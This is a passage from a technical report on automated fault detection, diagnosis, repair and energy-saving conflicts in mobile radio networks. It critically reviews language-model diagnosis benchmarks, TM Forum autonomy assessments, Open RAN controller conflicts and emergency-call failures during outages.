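| Quiet suburb | 2 | 1 hour |
| Remote valley | 0.2 | 8 hours 45 minutes |

Silent faults therefore last longest in cells with few users, often in places that no other cell covers. The detector could react sooner if it were set to allow a higher chance of error, but it would then flag more healthy cells.

Some silent faults are partial. A cell may connect phones normally but pass no data, so its connection counters look fine. To detect this fault, software has to compare several counters with each other, with the cell's history and with neighbouring cells. It also needs the sleep schedule, or it will report sleeping cells as broken.

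### Why most flagged cells may be healthy

Because faulty cells are rare, even an accurate detector is a poor trigger for automatic repairs. Suppose a network has 10,000 cells, 10 of them faulty, and a detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy cells. It would flag about 100 healthy cells and about 10 faulty ones.

| | Cells | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 9.9 |
| Healthy | 9,990 | 99.9 |
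| Total | 10,000 | 109.8 |

Only 9% of the flagged cells are faulty. Software that reset every flagged cell would reset about ten working cells for each broken one.

Resetting the cells may still be worthwhile if a reset disrupts service only briefly. Suppose it takes a cell off the air for five minutes and cures every silent fault, each of which would otherwise last 12 hours. In one round of resets, users of healthy cells would lose about 8 hours of service in total, and users of faulty cells would gain about 119.

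But a detector that reads 15-minute counters runs 96 times a day. If its errors were independent, it would flag healthy cells about 9,600 times a day, and the resets would cause about 800 hours of lost service. In practice, the errors would cluster. A cell at a ferry terminal, with long quiet periods between boats, might trigger the detector every day, so the software would keep resetting a working cell.

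For nine in ten flagged cells to be faulty, the detector could wrongly flag only about one healthy cell in 9,000. Adding a second test is an easier way to reach that level, provided it makes different mistakes. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were fully independent, both tests would flag an average of 9.8 faulty cells and one healthy one. An automatic test call through the cell is close to independent, but a second model trained on the same counters isn't, because the same odd traffic would probably mislead both models.

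### From symptom to cause

Once software has flagged a cell, it has to find out why the cell is failing. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, define the task as finding the cause c with the highest probability

p(c | U, Y, s)

where U is the network's configuration, Y the measurements and s the symptom. Operators and researchers use four kinds of method.

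| Method | How it finds a cause | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | Engineers write a fault tree, a series of if-then checks | Faults for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Statistical classifier | A program learns from past tickets which patterns go with which cause | Rare or new faults, and errors in old tickets |
| Causal model | A map of what affects what, with a probability for each connection | Connections that are missing from the map or out of date |
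| Language model | A model reads logs, tables and manuals and writes a diagnosis | Fluent explanations that the data do not support |

Globe's figures illustrate the problem of rare faults. The company told TM Forum that its radio network had 63,054 faults between January and October 2025, of which 42,720 were failures of the external power supply. A program that always answered "power failure" would be right 68% of the time but would miss all 265 faults caused by an invalid parameter.

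A classifier can also learn the wrong fix from old tickets. If a worn-out laser makes a link fail intermittently, an engineer may reset the radio each time. The link recovers, as it would have without the reset, and the engineer records "fixed by reset" on the ticket. A classifier trained on these tickets will recommend a reset for the same fault.

A causal model represents the evidence each possible cause would produce. Suppose a cell is unreachable, and the possible causes are a power failure, a faulty transceiver (the part of the radio that sends and receives) and a fault on the link to the radio. Globe's counts put their probabilities at 78%, 15% and 7%. If 95% of power failures set off a power alarm (a figure invented for this example) and no such alarm has arrived, the probability of a power failure falls to 15%, while the transceiver rises to 58% and the link to 26%. The transceiver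 is now the most likely cause, but 58% is a weak basis for replacing it without another check.

A map of causes can also keep software from mistaking a symptom for a cause. In the example, the neighbouring cells fill up whenever the link fails. A program that examines only one neighbour detects an overload and may move some users to the least busy cell nearby. That is the cell with the failing link, so those users lose service the next time the link fails. A program that can trace the overload to the link would check the link and leave the neighbour's settings alone. Such maps are hard to build, and Sana and colleagues note that methods that learn them from data often cover only a single base station.

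### Language models in tests

According to *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026), operators are deploying AI agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, and hope eventually to let the agents act on their own. The published evidence on how well language models diagnose faults comes mostly from simulations, laboratory tests and written questions.

TeleLogs is a public set of simulated cases that Sana and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, released in July 2025. In each case, a test vehicle drives through a 5G network and its download speed drops below 600 Mbps. A language model receives second-by-second measurements and the antenna settings, and has to pick which of eight causes explains the drop.

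The team first trained its own models to imitate written explanations that ended in the right answer. It then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right cause and 0 for any other. The team also ran a version of the test with the causes renumbered and the tables in a different order.

| Model | Correct, original test | Correct, reordered test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among eight | 12.5% | 12.5% |
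| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained for the task | 18.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained for the task | 33.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 87.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained | 95.9% | 93.2% |

The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The smallest trained model lost almost 12 points when only the numbering and order changed. Neither should affect a diagnosis, so part of its original score must have come from the layout of the questions. The largest trained model depended on the layout much less.

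Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues at Samsung (2026) gave a small model more guidance in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*. Their method first puts the key facts, such as the vehicle's top speed and the number of handovers, in fixed positions. The model then has to answer four yes-or-no questions before it names a cause: was the vehicle moving too fast, did it get too few resource blocks, did it go through too many handovers, and was it too far from the antenna? With this structure, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 94.2% of TeleLogs cases right.

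The comparisons in the study are less convincing. The same model with ordinary training scored 0.7%, far below random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Qwen3-32B without training scored 12.6%, compared with 33.8% in Sana and colleagues' test. How researchers phrase the question and read the answer can apparently change a model's score nearly threefold.

Neither team compared its models with a program of fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues explain that a "yes" to any of the four questions can identify the cause directly. If the eight causes are equally common, the questions identify the cause in half the cases and leave four possible causes in the rest. A program that asked the questions and guessed among those four when necessary would be right 50% + 50% × 25% = 62.5% of the time, nearly twice as often as the best untrained model. The trained models do better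 still, but their contribution is only the margin above 62.5%, and a few more rules might narrow it.

Zhou and colleagues also used TelecomTS, a set of measurements from a laboratory 5G network that carried live application traffic. Their method got 64.7% right, compared with 13.2% for the next best. The two tests pose different problems, so the drop from 94.2% does not show how much real equipment affects accuracy, but it is a good reason not to expect 94% in a live network.

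On TeleLogs, most of the remaining errors come from confusing three conditions that produce similar signals: an antenna that points too steeply downwards, a stronger neighbouring cell, and cells that overlap too much. These need different repairs. Tilting the antenna up fixes the first, but if the problem is overlap, tilting it up can spread the signal further into neighbouring cells and make the interference worse.

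#### Explanations that the data do not support

Language models also explain their answers, and a good explanation helps an engineer check the diagnosis. Sana and colleagues print an example from their largest trained model. According to this example, the speed dropped because the vehicle stayed too long in one cell's "weak coverage area" before moving to another. But the same text places the vehicle 5 to 20 metres from the antenna, and the measurements show a strong signal of roughly −80 dBm from both cells. The text also describes the second cell as about ten times faster, but the speeds it quotes, 13.23 and 346.52 Mbps, differ by a factor of 26.

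The model's final choice, "a neighboring cell provides higher throughput", may well match the answer key, but it is closer to a symptom than a cause. The paper's formal list instead has misconfigured handover thresholds, which an engineer can correct. Someone who relied on the model's explanation might adjust the antenna to improve coverage and leave the faulty handover setting in place. Training did not discourage errors in the explanation, because the reward depended only on the final answer.

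Zhou and colleagues build their training explanations from the correct answer, the results of the four questions, and templates based on engineering rules. In their printed example, all four answers are negative, and the diagnosis given is that the antenna points too far down. A quick calculation supports this. The antenna is 30 metres up and tilted by 39 degrees, so the centre of its beam reaches the ground after about 37 metres, while the vehicle was up to 86 metres away. But the explanation doesn't include that calculation or rule out the two other causes still on the list, and an engineer would have to do both to trust it.

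#### Written fault descriptions

In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*, Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models 100 written 5G fault scenarios with no list of answers to choose from. They asked for a two-line explanation and a one-line answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 95.3% and GPT-5.4 Mini 98.3%.

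Three larger language models graded the answers, with no human experts involved. They were instructed to rely mainly on their own knowledge and to treat the reference answer as a guide. GPT-5.5 accepted 82% of Claude Haiku's answers, while the two Gemini models accepted about 94%. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among the graders shows consistency, not correctness. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake about how a network works.

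These scores are much higher than those of untrained models on TeleLogs, probably in good part because the tasks differ. In a written scenario, the relevant facts are already picked out, whereas on TeleLogs the model has to find them in tables of numbers. All three models also scored below 60% on questions about 3GPP and Open RAN specifications, so a model can recognise a described fault and still be wrong about the setting that would fix it.

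Hatami and colleagues tested a language model on raw logs from a laboratory core network rather than the RAN. They ran 118 experiments with five types of deliberate fault. Training raised the share of faults the model noticed from 30% to 93%. However, the instructions already told the model what to look for, such as a particular error message in the database log, which an ordinary text search would also find.

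#### What a fixed list of causes leaves out

Every TeleLogs case contains a fault with a single cause from the list of eight. But in a live network, most of the cells that a detector flags may be healthy, two faults can occur together, and the real cause may not be on the list. The worn-out laser is not on it, so a model restricted to those eight causes would misdiagnose it. The model also could not answer "nothing is wrong" or "I don't know".

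The mix of faults in TeleLogs also differs from Globe's. Two thirds of Globe's faults were power failures, which TeleLogs leaves out. One of the eight causes in TeleLogs is the test vehicle driving faster than 40 km/h, which no network repair can fix. The TeleLogs data are also unusually detailed, since operators do not have a car measuring every cell once a second.

TeleLogs reasonably imitates one real job, an engineer reviewing a drive test with a checklist, but it is a poor guide to unattended fault management. A more realistic test would include healthy cells and faults that aren't on the checklist, and would give credit for passing a case to a person. Sana and colleagues leave tests on real operator data to future work, as do Zhou and colleagues.

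### Choosing a repair and checking it

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. Most automatic repairs interrupt or weaken service somewhere.

| Repair | When it helps | What it can do to users |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the cell | Its software has hung | Drops every call in progress; may erase the logs that show the cause |
| Switch to a backup part or link | A part has failed and a spare is ready | Slows service if the backup has less capacity |
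| Restore the old software | A new version caused the fault | Takes the cell off the air during the change; brings back old faults |
| Adjust neighbouring cells to fill the gap | The cell will be off for hours | Weakens the signal for the neighbours' own users, or adds interference |

Suppose a new software version slows down 500 cells in a city, and a program correctly identifies the version as the cause. If it restores the old version on every cell at once, and each cell needs ten minutes to restart, users across the area go from slow service to no service for ten minutes. Restoring a few cells at a time would take longer but leave neighbouring cells on.

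Globe uses the last repair in the table. When a cell goes out of service, its system chooses new radio settings for the neighbouring cells, applies them, and checks whether the KPIs have improved.

This kind of check can record a success when the repair did nothing. Suppose the software resets the radio in response to the failing optical link, then watches the cell for an hour. If the link fails at random four times a day and the reset has no effect, the chance of an hour without a failure is still e^(−4/24), or 85%, so the software would usually record a success. It would have to watch for 18 hours to bring that chance below 5%. With a shorter watch, it may reset the radio after every failure, and each apparent success may become training data for the next model.

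Zhou and colleagues describe a way to train language models on the results of their repairs, with a reward when KPIs such as throughput improve in a simulator. A simulator can run the same hour with and without the repair, which makes the comparison fair. A live network cannot rerun an hour, so the nearest substitute is to compare the repaired cell with similar cells that had the same fault but did not get the repair. This requires leaving some faults unrepaired for a while.

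### What outside reviewers found at Globe

In November 2025, TM Forum's reviewers scored Globe's fault management at 3.23 on the autonomy scale from 0 to 5, below the 3.41 Globe had claimed. The score comes from TM Forum's *GB1059A RAN Fault Management Questionnaire v2.0.0*, which offers four answers to each question, from A (most autonomous) to D (least autonomous).

The reviewers called the solution mature overall but lowered several marks. Globe had claimed that its system turns goals, such as a maximum time out of service, into targets and policies. The reviewers found a well-automated chain from alarm to closed ticket, but no such goals. They also judged that the system uses fixed rules about how the equipment connects to work out which services a fibre cut affects, and lacks the "intelligent" model that an A requires.

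Fault location was graded A only for communications faults. Globe's system, for example, measures the distance to a fibre cut from both ends and sends the position to a technician. Equipment, power and security faults got a B, which means a person has to confirm the diagnosis. For communications faults, a person still has to confirm the choice of repair.

Some of the A marks have little evidence behind them. Globe's stated policy was to document the most common fault in each category, but it did so in only two of the four. For communications, it documented faults on the link between the processing unit and the radio (3,701 faults), although faults in the cabling to the antenna were more common (4,046). The category got an A for prediction, even though Globe's table gives the prediction of cabling faults a D.

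The security fault Globe documented was expired certificates, which did not occur once in the ten months. Globe recorded 994 attempts at unauthorised access in the same period. The reviewers counted the expiry warning as a prediction, a solution and a decision, and gave it an A for each.

Environmental faults, nearly all of them power failures, carry 70% of the weight. The system can predict when a site's backup battery will run out, but the reviewers had to ask whether it compares remedies, such as starting a diesel generator or sending a technician. They accepted an A for execution in this category but said a concrete example would help.

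The report gives no figure for how often the diagnoses are right. It includes an example in which the system warned on 27 September of a link fault that occurred on 2 October, but it does not count false alarms or missed faults. Chunghwa Telecom's *RAN Fault Management Level Assessment* gives the Taiwanese operator a 3.7 on the same questionnaire. The higher score means that Chunghwa has automated more of the process, not necessarily that it diagnoses faults more accurately.

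### DNB and the other 2%

TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reported in November that the Malaysian operator DNB had received a Level 4 validation for RAN fault management. The validation covers equipment, communications and environmental faults, but not the other two categories in the assessment. DNB says the covered faults make up 98% of the incidents in its daily operations, according to Voice&Data, which also mentions that people still supervise the system. DNB's earlier Level 4 validation covered only throughput management (Ericsson, 2025). There seems to be no public report on the fault management validation with evidence like Globe's.

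The 98% figure is plausible, since the same three categories account for 94% of all recorded faults at Globe, or 97% excluding those it labels "other". Judging by Globe's table, DNB's two missing categories are probably processing errors, which include invalid parameters, and security.

Two per cent is a share of incidents, which vary greatly in size. Suppose an operator has 1,000 incidents in a year. In 999 of them, one site is off the air for two hours, for a total of 1,998 site-hours. In the other, somebody enters a wrong parameter and the management system sends it to 2,000 sites, which are down for three hours. That incident accounts for 6,000 site-hours, three quarters of the year's total. This is a practical concern because TM Forum itself claims that human error during network changes causes most outages, and a wrong parameter would belong to a category that DNB's validation does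 not cover.

Security incidents are also rare, but an intruder may be able to suppress alarms or imitate an ordinary fault. If the software responds with a reset, it could destroy evidence investigators need.

Silent cell faults may be missing from both the 2% and the 98%, because an operator can record an incident only after an alarm, a counter or a customer complaint reveals it. If a silent fault in a remote valley clears before anyone complains, it never enters the statistics, and the software appears to handle a larger share of faults than it does.

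## When fault repair, energy saving and other controllers interfere

The fault-repair program is rarely the only one acting on a cell. Others put cells to sleep, move phones away from busy cells, or adjust transmit power to improve coverage. Each can follow its own rules and still undo another program's work.

### Sleep that looks like failure

A cell carries no traffic when energy-saving software has put it to sleep or when it has broken down. If diagnosis software misclassifies a sleeping cell as faulty, it may reset the cell. The reset interrupts nobody, since no phones are using the cell, but it wastes energy and adds wear. The energy-saving software then puts the cell back to sleep, the diagnosis software again detects no traffic, and the cycle can repeat all night.

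Repairs that change neighbouring cells can do more harm. A system like Globe's, which changes the neighbours' radio settings when a cell goes out of service, could also change them when a cell is only asleep. When that cell wakes, the neighbours' extended signals may interfere with it. An energy-saving program may also change those settings, since 3GPP's *Definitions of terms, symbols and abbreviations* provides for a neighbour to extend its coverage while a cell sleeps. The repair program or the energy-saving program may then reverse a change that the other still depends on.

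The opposite mistake is to assume that a broken cell is asleep. If a cell fails at a random moment during a six-hour sleep and nobody notices until it is due to wake, the fault stays hidden for three hours on average. Users aren't affected unless the network needs the cell, but the operator is counting on reserve capacity it no longer has.

For 5G, 3GPP's *Concepts and overview* specifies that a cell's energy-saving state is not a fault, and that equipment should raise no alarm for any condition resulting from it. This is sensible, because thousands of routine alarms every night would make real faults hard to spot. But the supplier has to write the alarm filter narrowly, because one that suppresses every alarm from a cell in this state will also suppress alarms for unrelated faults, such as a cut fibre.

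#### Counting lost time by cause

For 3G, 3GPP's *Radio resource utilization related measurements* defines a counter that records how many seconds a cell was unavailable, divided by cause into manual intervention, transport problems, energy saving and faults. According to 3GPP's *Monitoring of Energy Saving*, operators need this breakdown because they switch cells off on purpose to save energy and should be able to subtract that time from total downtime.

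Suppose a cell sleeps for six hours a night and breaks down once in a 30-day month, for three hours during the day. It is unavailable for 183 of 720 hours, or 25.4%, compared with 25.0% without the fault, so a manager would hardly notice the difference. If the operator excludes the sleep, the cell failed for three of the 540 hours when it should have been on, or 0.6%, which the operator can compare with other cells.

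5G seems to have no direct equivalent. The nearest measurements in 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; 5G performance measurements* (2025) are a cell's total time in service, its total outage time and the average length of an outage. The outage total is not broken down by cause, and the specification lists no base-station measurement for time lost to energy saving. Its definition of outage covers "active" cells and does not mention sleep, so one supplier might count a night's sleep as an outage while another leaves it out.

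5G instead records the difference in the cell's status. The data model in 3GPP's *Rel-20 CR TS 28.541 Clarify usage of CESManagementFunction* (2025), a clarification proposed by Nokia, has an energy-saving state that is separate from the operational state, which indicates whether the cell is able to work. Together with the traffic counters, the two should allow software to distinguish most cases:

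| Energy-saving state | Operational state | Data carried | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not saving | Enabled | Some | Working normally |
| Saving | Enabled | None | Asleep |
| Not saving | Disabled | None | Failed |
| Saving | Disabled | None | Failed while asleep |
| Not saving | Enabled | None | No users, or a silent cell fault |

Equipment can send a notification whenever the energy-saving state changes, so an operator could rebuild the 3G counter by adding up the time between notifications. If a notification were lost, overnight energy saving would look like a failure, or a failure would look like energy saving.

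The operator cannot tell from the status or the counter that a cell has failed to wake, as some did in the 2023 trial. The cell's state may remain "saving", and the 3G counter could then include the extra time as intended energy saving. To detect the failure, the operator also has to record when the cell should have woken.

Software can test a sleeping cell more directly. 3GPP defines a cell in an energy-saving state as still controllable, so the management system can query it and treat a missing reply as a fault. Some cells also support probing, in which the cell becomes visible to phones and takes measurements but carries no traffic. 3GPP intends probing for deciding whether to wake the cell, but a short probe each night could also reveal a cell that can no longer transmit.

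### Three cells and three controllers

In this invented example, three overlapping cells serve a town, and each has 100 blocks. Hill is the coverage cell, Station is a capacity cell, and Market is a cell on a nearby mast. Three programs control them:

- The energy-saving program puts Station to sleep once Station and Hill together have used fewer than 60 blocks for ten minutes. It wakes Station once Hill has used more than 70 for five minutes.
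- The load balancer checks Hill every minute. If Hill uses more than 80 blocks, it moves phones to whichever neighbour is awake and has the most free blocks.
- The fault-repair program resets any cell that has carried no data for two full 15-minute periods. It has no access to the energy-saving state.

| Time | What happens | Blocks in use on Hill |
|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | Station goes to sleep and its phones move to Hill | 45 |
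| 23:20 | Market's software crashes and its phones move to Hill | 95 |
| 23:22 | Market restarts and accepts phones, but passes no data and raises no alarm | 95 |
| 23:23 | The load balancer moves phones from Hill to Market, which looks empty | 55 |
| 23:25 | Station stays asleep, because Hill's load is now below 70 | 55 |
| 23:30 | The fault-repair program resets Station | 55 |
| 23:32 | Station comes back on and takes its usual phones | 40 |
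| 23:42 | Station goes back to sleep | 55 |
| 00:00 | The fault-repair program resets Market, and the phones there move to Hill | 95 |
| 00:02 | Market restarts, works properly and takes its phones back | 45 |

The phones that the load balancer moved had no data for 37 minutes. All three programs followed their rules, and Station could have carried the traffic the whole time.

The load balancer did the most damage. It sent phones to a cell that could not serve them, which lowered Hill's load two minutes before the energy-saving program would have woken Station. The outcome would have been better if Market, the broken cell, had restarted at 23:27 instead of 23:22, because Station would already have been awake and the load balancer could have sent the phones there.

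The fault-repair program reset Station, the healthy cell, half an hour before the broken one because Station had been without traffic for longer. The program would log this reset as a success, since traffic returned to Station afterwards.

Base stations already exchange some of the information that was missing here. Under 3GPP's *Intra-system energy saving*, a base station that switches off a capacity cell notifies all its neighbours, and a neighbour that needs capacity may request that the cell be switched back on. Hill's base station could have requested Station as soon as Market's phones arrived. A base station that moves phones off a cell before sleep may also include the reason in the handover, which helps the receiving cell choose where to send those phones later. The phones that left Market after the crash connected to Hill on their own, so Hill received no reason for their move.

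A simple fixed rule would have prevented most of the harm. The load balancer could move two or three phones to Market, check that they receive data, and only then move the rest. If the fault-repair program had had access to the energy-saving state, it would not have reset Station, but Market would not have come back any sooner.

### Conflicts between Open RAN programs

In Open RAN, programs from different suppliers may control the same cell. The O-RAN Alliance recognises three classes of conflict between xApps, and researchers also apply these classes more widely.

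| Conflict | What the programs do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Set the same parameter to different values | One program lowers a cell's transmit power to save energy, and another raises it to improve coverage |
| Indirect | Set different parameters that affect the same result | One program switches off a cell, another changes handover settings, and both alter the load on a neighbour |
| Implicit | Affect each other through a side effect that nobody has mapped | A new sleep schedule changes the paths that phones take between cells, and a program that prevents failed handovers stops working well |

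A direct conflict is the easiest to notice because two controllers send contradictory commands for the same setting. Both commands may be reasonable. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) studies the example in the table, where lowering power saves energy and reduces interference between cells, while raising it gives phones a better signal and increases total throughput.

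Energy saving and load balancing usually conflict indirectly. Suppose three similar cells have 60 blocks of traffic between them. A load balancer tries to put 20 on each, but the energy-saving program would save the most energy with all 60 on one cell and the other two asleep. Each time the load balancer evens out the traffic, all three cells are lightly used, so the energy-saving program switches one off. The remaining cells then fill up, and the load balancer starts again. Because the two programs never set the same parameter, software that looks only for contradictory commands would miss the conflict.

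Conflicts can also start higher up, in the policies that rApps send to xApps. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) adds a class of conflict in which an xApp could meet either of two policies alone but cannot meet both under current conditions. Giving each policy its own xApp might help. In another class, the targets themselves are incompatible, so somebody has to change one of them. For example, if a site needs all its cells to provide 25 Mbps everywhere, no software can guarantee that speed and also halve the site's energy use overnight.

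#### Finding a conflict

An operator could list every parameter that each program changes and every KPI that it affects, but suppliers may not disclose this, and an implicit conflict is by definition missing from the list. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) proposes a program that estimates from network data which parameters influence which KPIs, draws these links as a graph, and searches the graph for patterns that match each class of conflict. The program would run in the slower, non-real-time controller, where it could alert the operator or issue a policy that triggers a remedy.

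Other methods detect a conflict only after a KPI gets worse. In a simulation in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving xApp cuts a cell's transmit power, and throughput drops below the promised level. When throughput has stayed below that level for ten seconds, the software classifies the event as a direct conflict with an xApp that manages handovers. An optimisation method called QACM then chooses an intermediate power level, and throughput and energy efficiency return to acceptable values.

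Waiting ten seconds avoids reacting to every brief dip, but an xApp could make 10 to 1,000 more decisions in that time. The published trace also shows only one conflict over one parameter. When two programs set different values for a numeric parameter, it is easy to compromise on a value in between, but there is no setting between a cell that is on and one that is fully off.

#### Deciding whether to intervene

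Stepping in has costs of its own. It can cancel an energy saving or trigger more handovers, and some conflicts end without help. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) therefore compares the expected loss from leaving a conflict alone with the cost of resolving it. In its simplest form, the rule is to intervene only if

expected loss without intervention − loss that remains after intervention > cost of intervention

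For example, a conflict might do 10 units of harm if it persists and none if it clears by itself. Intervening has drawbacks equivalent to 3 units of harm and leaves 1 unit of harm from the conflict, whether or not it would have persisted. If the conflict is certain to persist, intervening is worthwhile because it reduces the total loss from 10 units to 4. If there is only a 30% chance that it will persist, intervening raises the expected loss from 3 units to 4.

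*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulated a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp that sent opposing requests for transmit power. Conflict-management software chose whether to tolerate each conflict, wait or intervene, based on how long the conflict had lasted and how confidently a model could predict the affected KPI. This reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. The radio's energy efficiency was 2.6% higher than with no conflict management, and about the same as under a fixed rule that always favours one xApp.

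The energy gain is small, so the main benefit is fewer needless changes. The method also gives a statistical guarantee for the signal strength that phones receive. It relies on conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals from a model's past errors, so the guarantee would be weakest on an unusual night. Calls can also fail when the signal is strong, as in the silent fault in Market.

These results come from simulations with few programs and do not show how often conflicts occur in commercial networks. An operator could prevent every direct conflict without any learning software by letting only one program control each parameter, but the energy saver and load balancer above would still work against each other.

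### One mistake in thousands of cells

Cells overlap, so the network can usually absorb a single mistake. If software wrongly switches off one capacity cell, another may have room for its phones. This protection depends on mistakes happening at different times.

Suppose phones in a square can use any of three capacity cells, and software wrongly switches off each of them in 1% of all quarter-hours. If the errors are independent, all three cells are off together in

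0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one quarter-hour in a million, which is about once in 28 years. If one wrong forecast controls all three, they are off together in 1% of quarter-hours, or about once a day. Even if only a tenth of each cell's errors have a shared cause, all three fail together about every ten days.

The average error rate does not reveal this danger. In a network of 5,000 such cells, each wrongly off 1% of the time, an average of 50 are wrongly off at any moment. If the errors are independent, the number usually stays between 36 and 64. If every cell makes the same mistake at the same moment, none are wrongly off 99% of the time, but all 5,000 are off for the other 1%, causing regional failures.

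Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, but no one seems to have published a measurement of where. Some correlation is likely. An operator may use one forecasting model for a whole region, and a storm or a public holiday can mislead it everywhere at once. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Rogue Cell* that one near-real-time controller in Open RAN can affect service for hundreds or thousands of phones.

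A faulty data feed can have the same effect even if the model is good. Suppose the server that collects load counters fails at 6 p.m. and fills the gaps with zeros. A central energy-saving program would treat 2,000 busy capacity cells as having no traffic and put them to sleep. In the centralised procedure that 3GPP describes, the same function also uses collected load data to decide when to wake the cells, so the false zeros could keep them asleep. Base stations that decide from local measurements would not depend on this feed, although a faulty software update could still give all of them the same wrong rule.

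#### Keeping mistakes apart

The operator can have the program reject data that show an implausible change, such as 2,000 cells falling from normal traffic to zero in one interval. When data fail this check, the safe default is to keep the capacity cells on, which would use some extra electricity during an evening of false zeros.

The operator can also limit how many cells may go to sleep at once. With a limit of 50 every 15 minutes, a shutdown triggered by the faulty feed would take ten hours to reach all 2,000 cells, which gives engineers time to react. But a legitimate nightly shutdown would take just as long and save very little energy. A local limit is better, for example a rule that at least one of any three overlapping capacity cells must stay on. This would reduce the energy saved every night, even if the failure it protects against never happens.

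Varying settings by location also helps. Nokia's proposed data model lets the operator give neighbouring cells different load limits and waiting times, so that they go to sleep in sequence. Energy-saving settings lower in the network's hierarchy also override those above them, so an engineer could give a hospital's site cautious limits that a wrong regional limit would not replace. Sites without their own settings would still follow the regional value.

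Using several forecasting models adds less protection if they all learn from the same counters. Letting some base stations follow a fixed rule based on their own measurements would be more effective, as long as those stations are spread among the others.

### Falsified measurements

An attacker can cause the same kind of error by supplying false data. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a laboratory network with 4G and 5G equipment that transmitted over the air. The tests used an xApp that decides whether a radio signal has interference. One version of the xApp uses images of the radio spectrum, and the other uses performance measurements.

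| Input | Accuracy with true data | With falsified data | With falsified data and the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum images | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Performance measurements | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

The xApp answers yes or no, so random guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means that small changes to the data reversed nearly every answer, and the network's performance fell as a result.

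The defence, called distillation, trains a new model to reproduce an existing model's degrees of confidence rather than yes-or-no answers. This can make the new model less sensitive to small changes in its input. In the test, it worked better than the more common approach of training a model on falsified examples. The result applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find others that work.

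Aizikovich and colleagues studied a network in which different companies run different cells, and one company falsifies its cell's performance reports. A company might do this because operators may earn money for each user their cells serve. The team connected a simulated radio network to open-source controller software that moves phones to the cell with the best predicted service. The dishonest cell received 248.5% more users than it should have, about three and a half times its proper share. As with Market, the software sent phones to a cell because its data overstated its service.

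The team's defence learns how each cell's reports normally relate to those from the rest of the network, and flags reports that don't fit. It classified 99.2% of cases correctly in the simulation. As with fault detectors, most of the cells it flags in a large network could be sending accurate reports, so it would be safer to ignore the suspect reports for a while than to cut the cells off.

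## What users lose when mobile service fails

A mistake by energy-saving or fault-repair software may slow a video or stop someone from calling an ambulance. The outcome depends on which nearby cells still work and whether phones can find them. This table lists the losses from mildest to most serious.

| What users lose | Errors that can cause it |
|---|---|
| Speed, while calls still work | A capacity cell sleeps when users need it or fails to wake, or software mutes too many antennas |
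| A call, which drops or does not connect | Too many phones move to another cell at once, or repair software resets a working cell |
| All signal from their own operator | A capacity cell sleeps where no coverage cell reaches, or the coverage cell fails while the others sleep |
| Emergency calls | The signal disappears where no other operator has coverage, or a faulty cell keeps broadcasting and phones stay with it |

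### What the coverage cell prevents

When energy-saving software wrongly switches off a cell, users usually suffer nothing worse than slow data and a few dropped calls, because the software is allowed to switch off capacity cells but not coverage cells. The phones move to the coverage cell, and as it fills up, data slows first. Calls need very little capacity, and networks give them priority over data, according to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a report by the UK communications regulator, Ofcom. A call may drop during the move, but the user can usually redial at once.

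This protection fails where the coverage cell's signal does not reach or when that cell breaks down. It also depends on accurate records. If an engineer enters a coverage cell in the database as a capacity cell, the software will treat it as a cell it is allowed to put to sleep.

Coverage cells also break, so fault-repair software has to work on them. If it needlessly resets one at 3 a.m. while the capacity cells are asleep, the site stops transmitting on that whole side until the cell restarts. One wrong repair can therefore do more harm than one wrong switch-off, although its effects may last minutes rather than hours.

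### Emergency calls over another operator's network

People who lose their own operator's signal can often still reach the emergency services. A phone that finds no usable signal from its own network selects any other network it can receive, which will carry emergency calls but not ordinary ones. Ofcom calls this the limited service state, Australians call it "camping on", and iPhones display "SOS".

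Switching to another network works best when the home network's signal has disappeared completely. A phone receives nothing from a cell that has lost power or that software has put fully to sleep, so it looks for another network. If the home network keeps broadcasting but cannot carry calls, the phone may stay on it.

In November 2023, the Australian operator Optus had a nationwide outage. Its 4G and 5G towers shut down, but its 3G towers kept transmitting. Some phones tried to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, through those 3G towers and received an error signal instead of looking for another network, according to an official review quoted in ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024). Operators are supposed to prevent this by "wilting" their towers, or powering down the signal so that phones look for another network. Some Triple Zero calls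 were disrupted mainly because 3G towers failed to wilt, according to the Australian government in the Minister for Communications' *Bean Review nationwide Optus outage* (2024).

The American operator AT&T had a network outage in February 2024. Phones in SOS mode could reach 911 if they had attached to another operator's tower, but not if they had attached to an AT&T tower, according to the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

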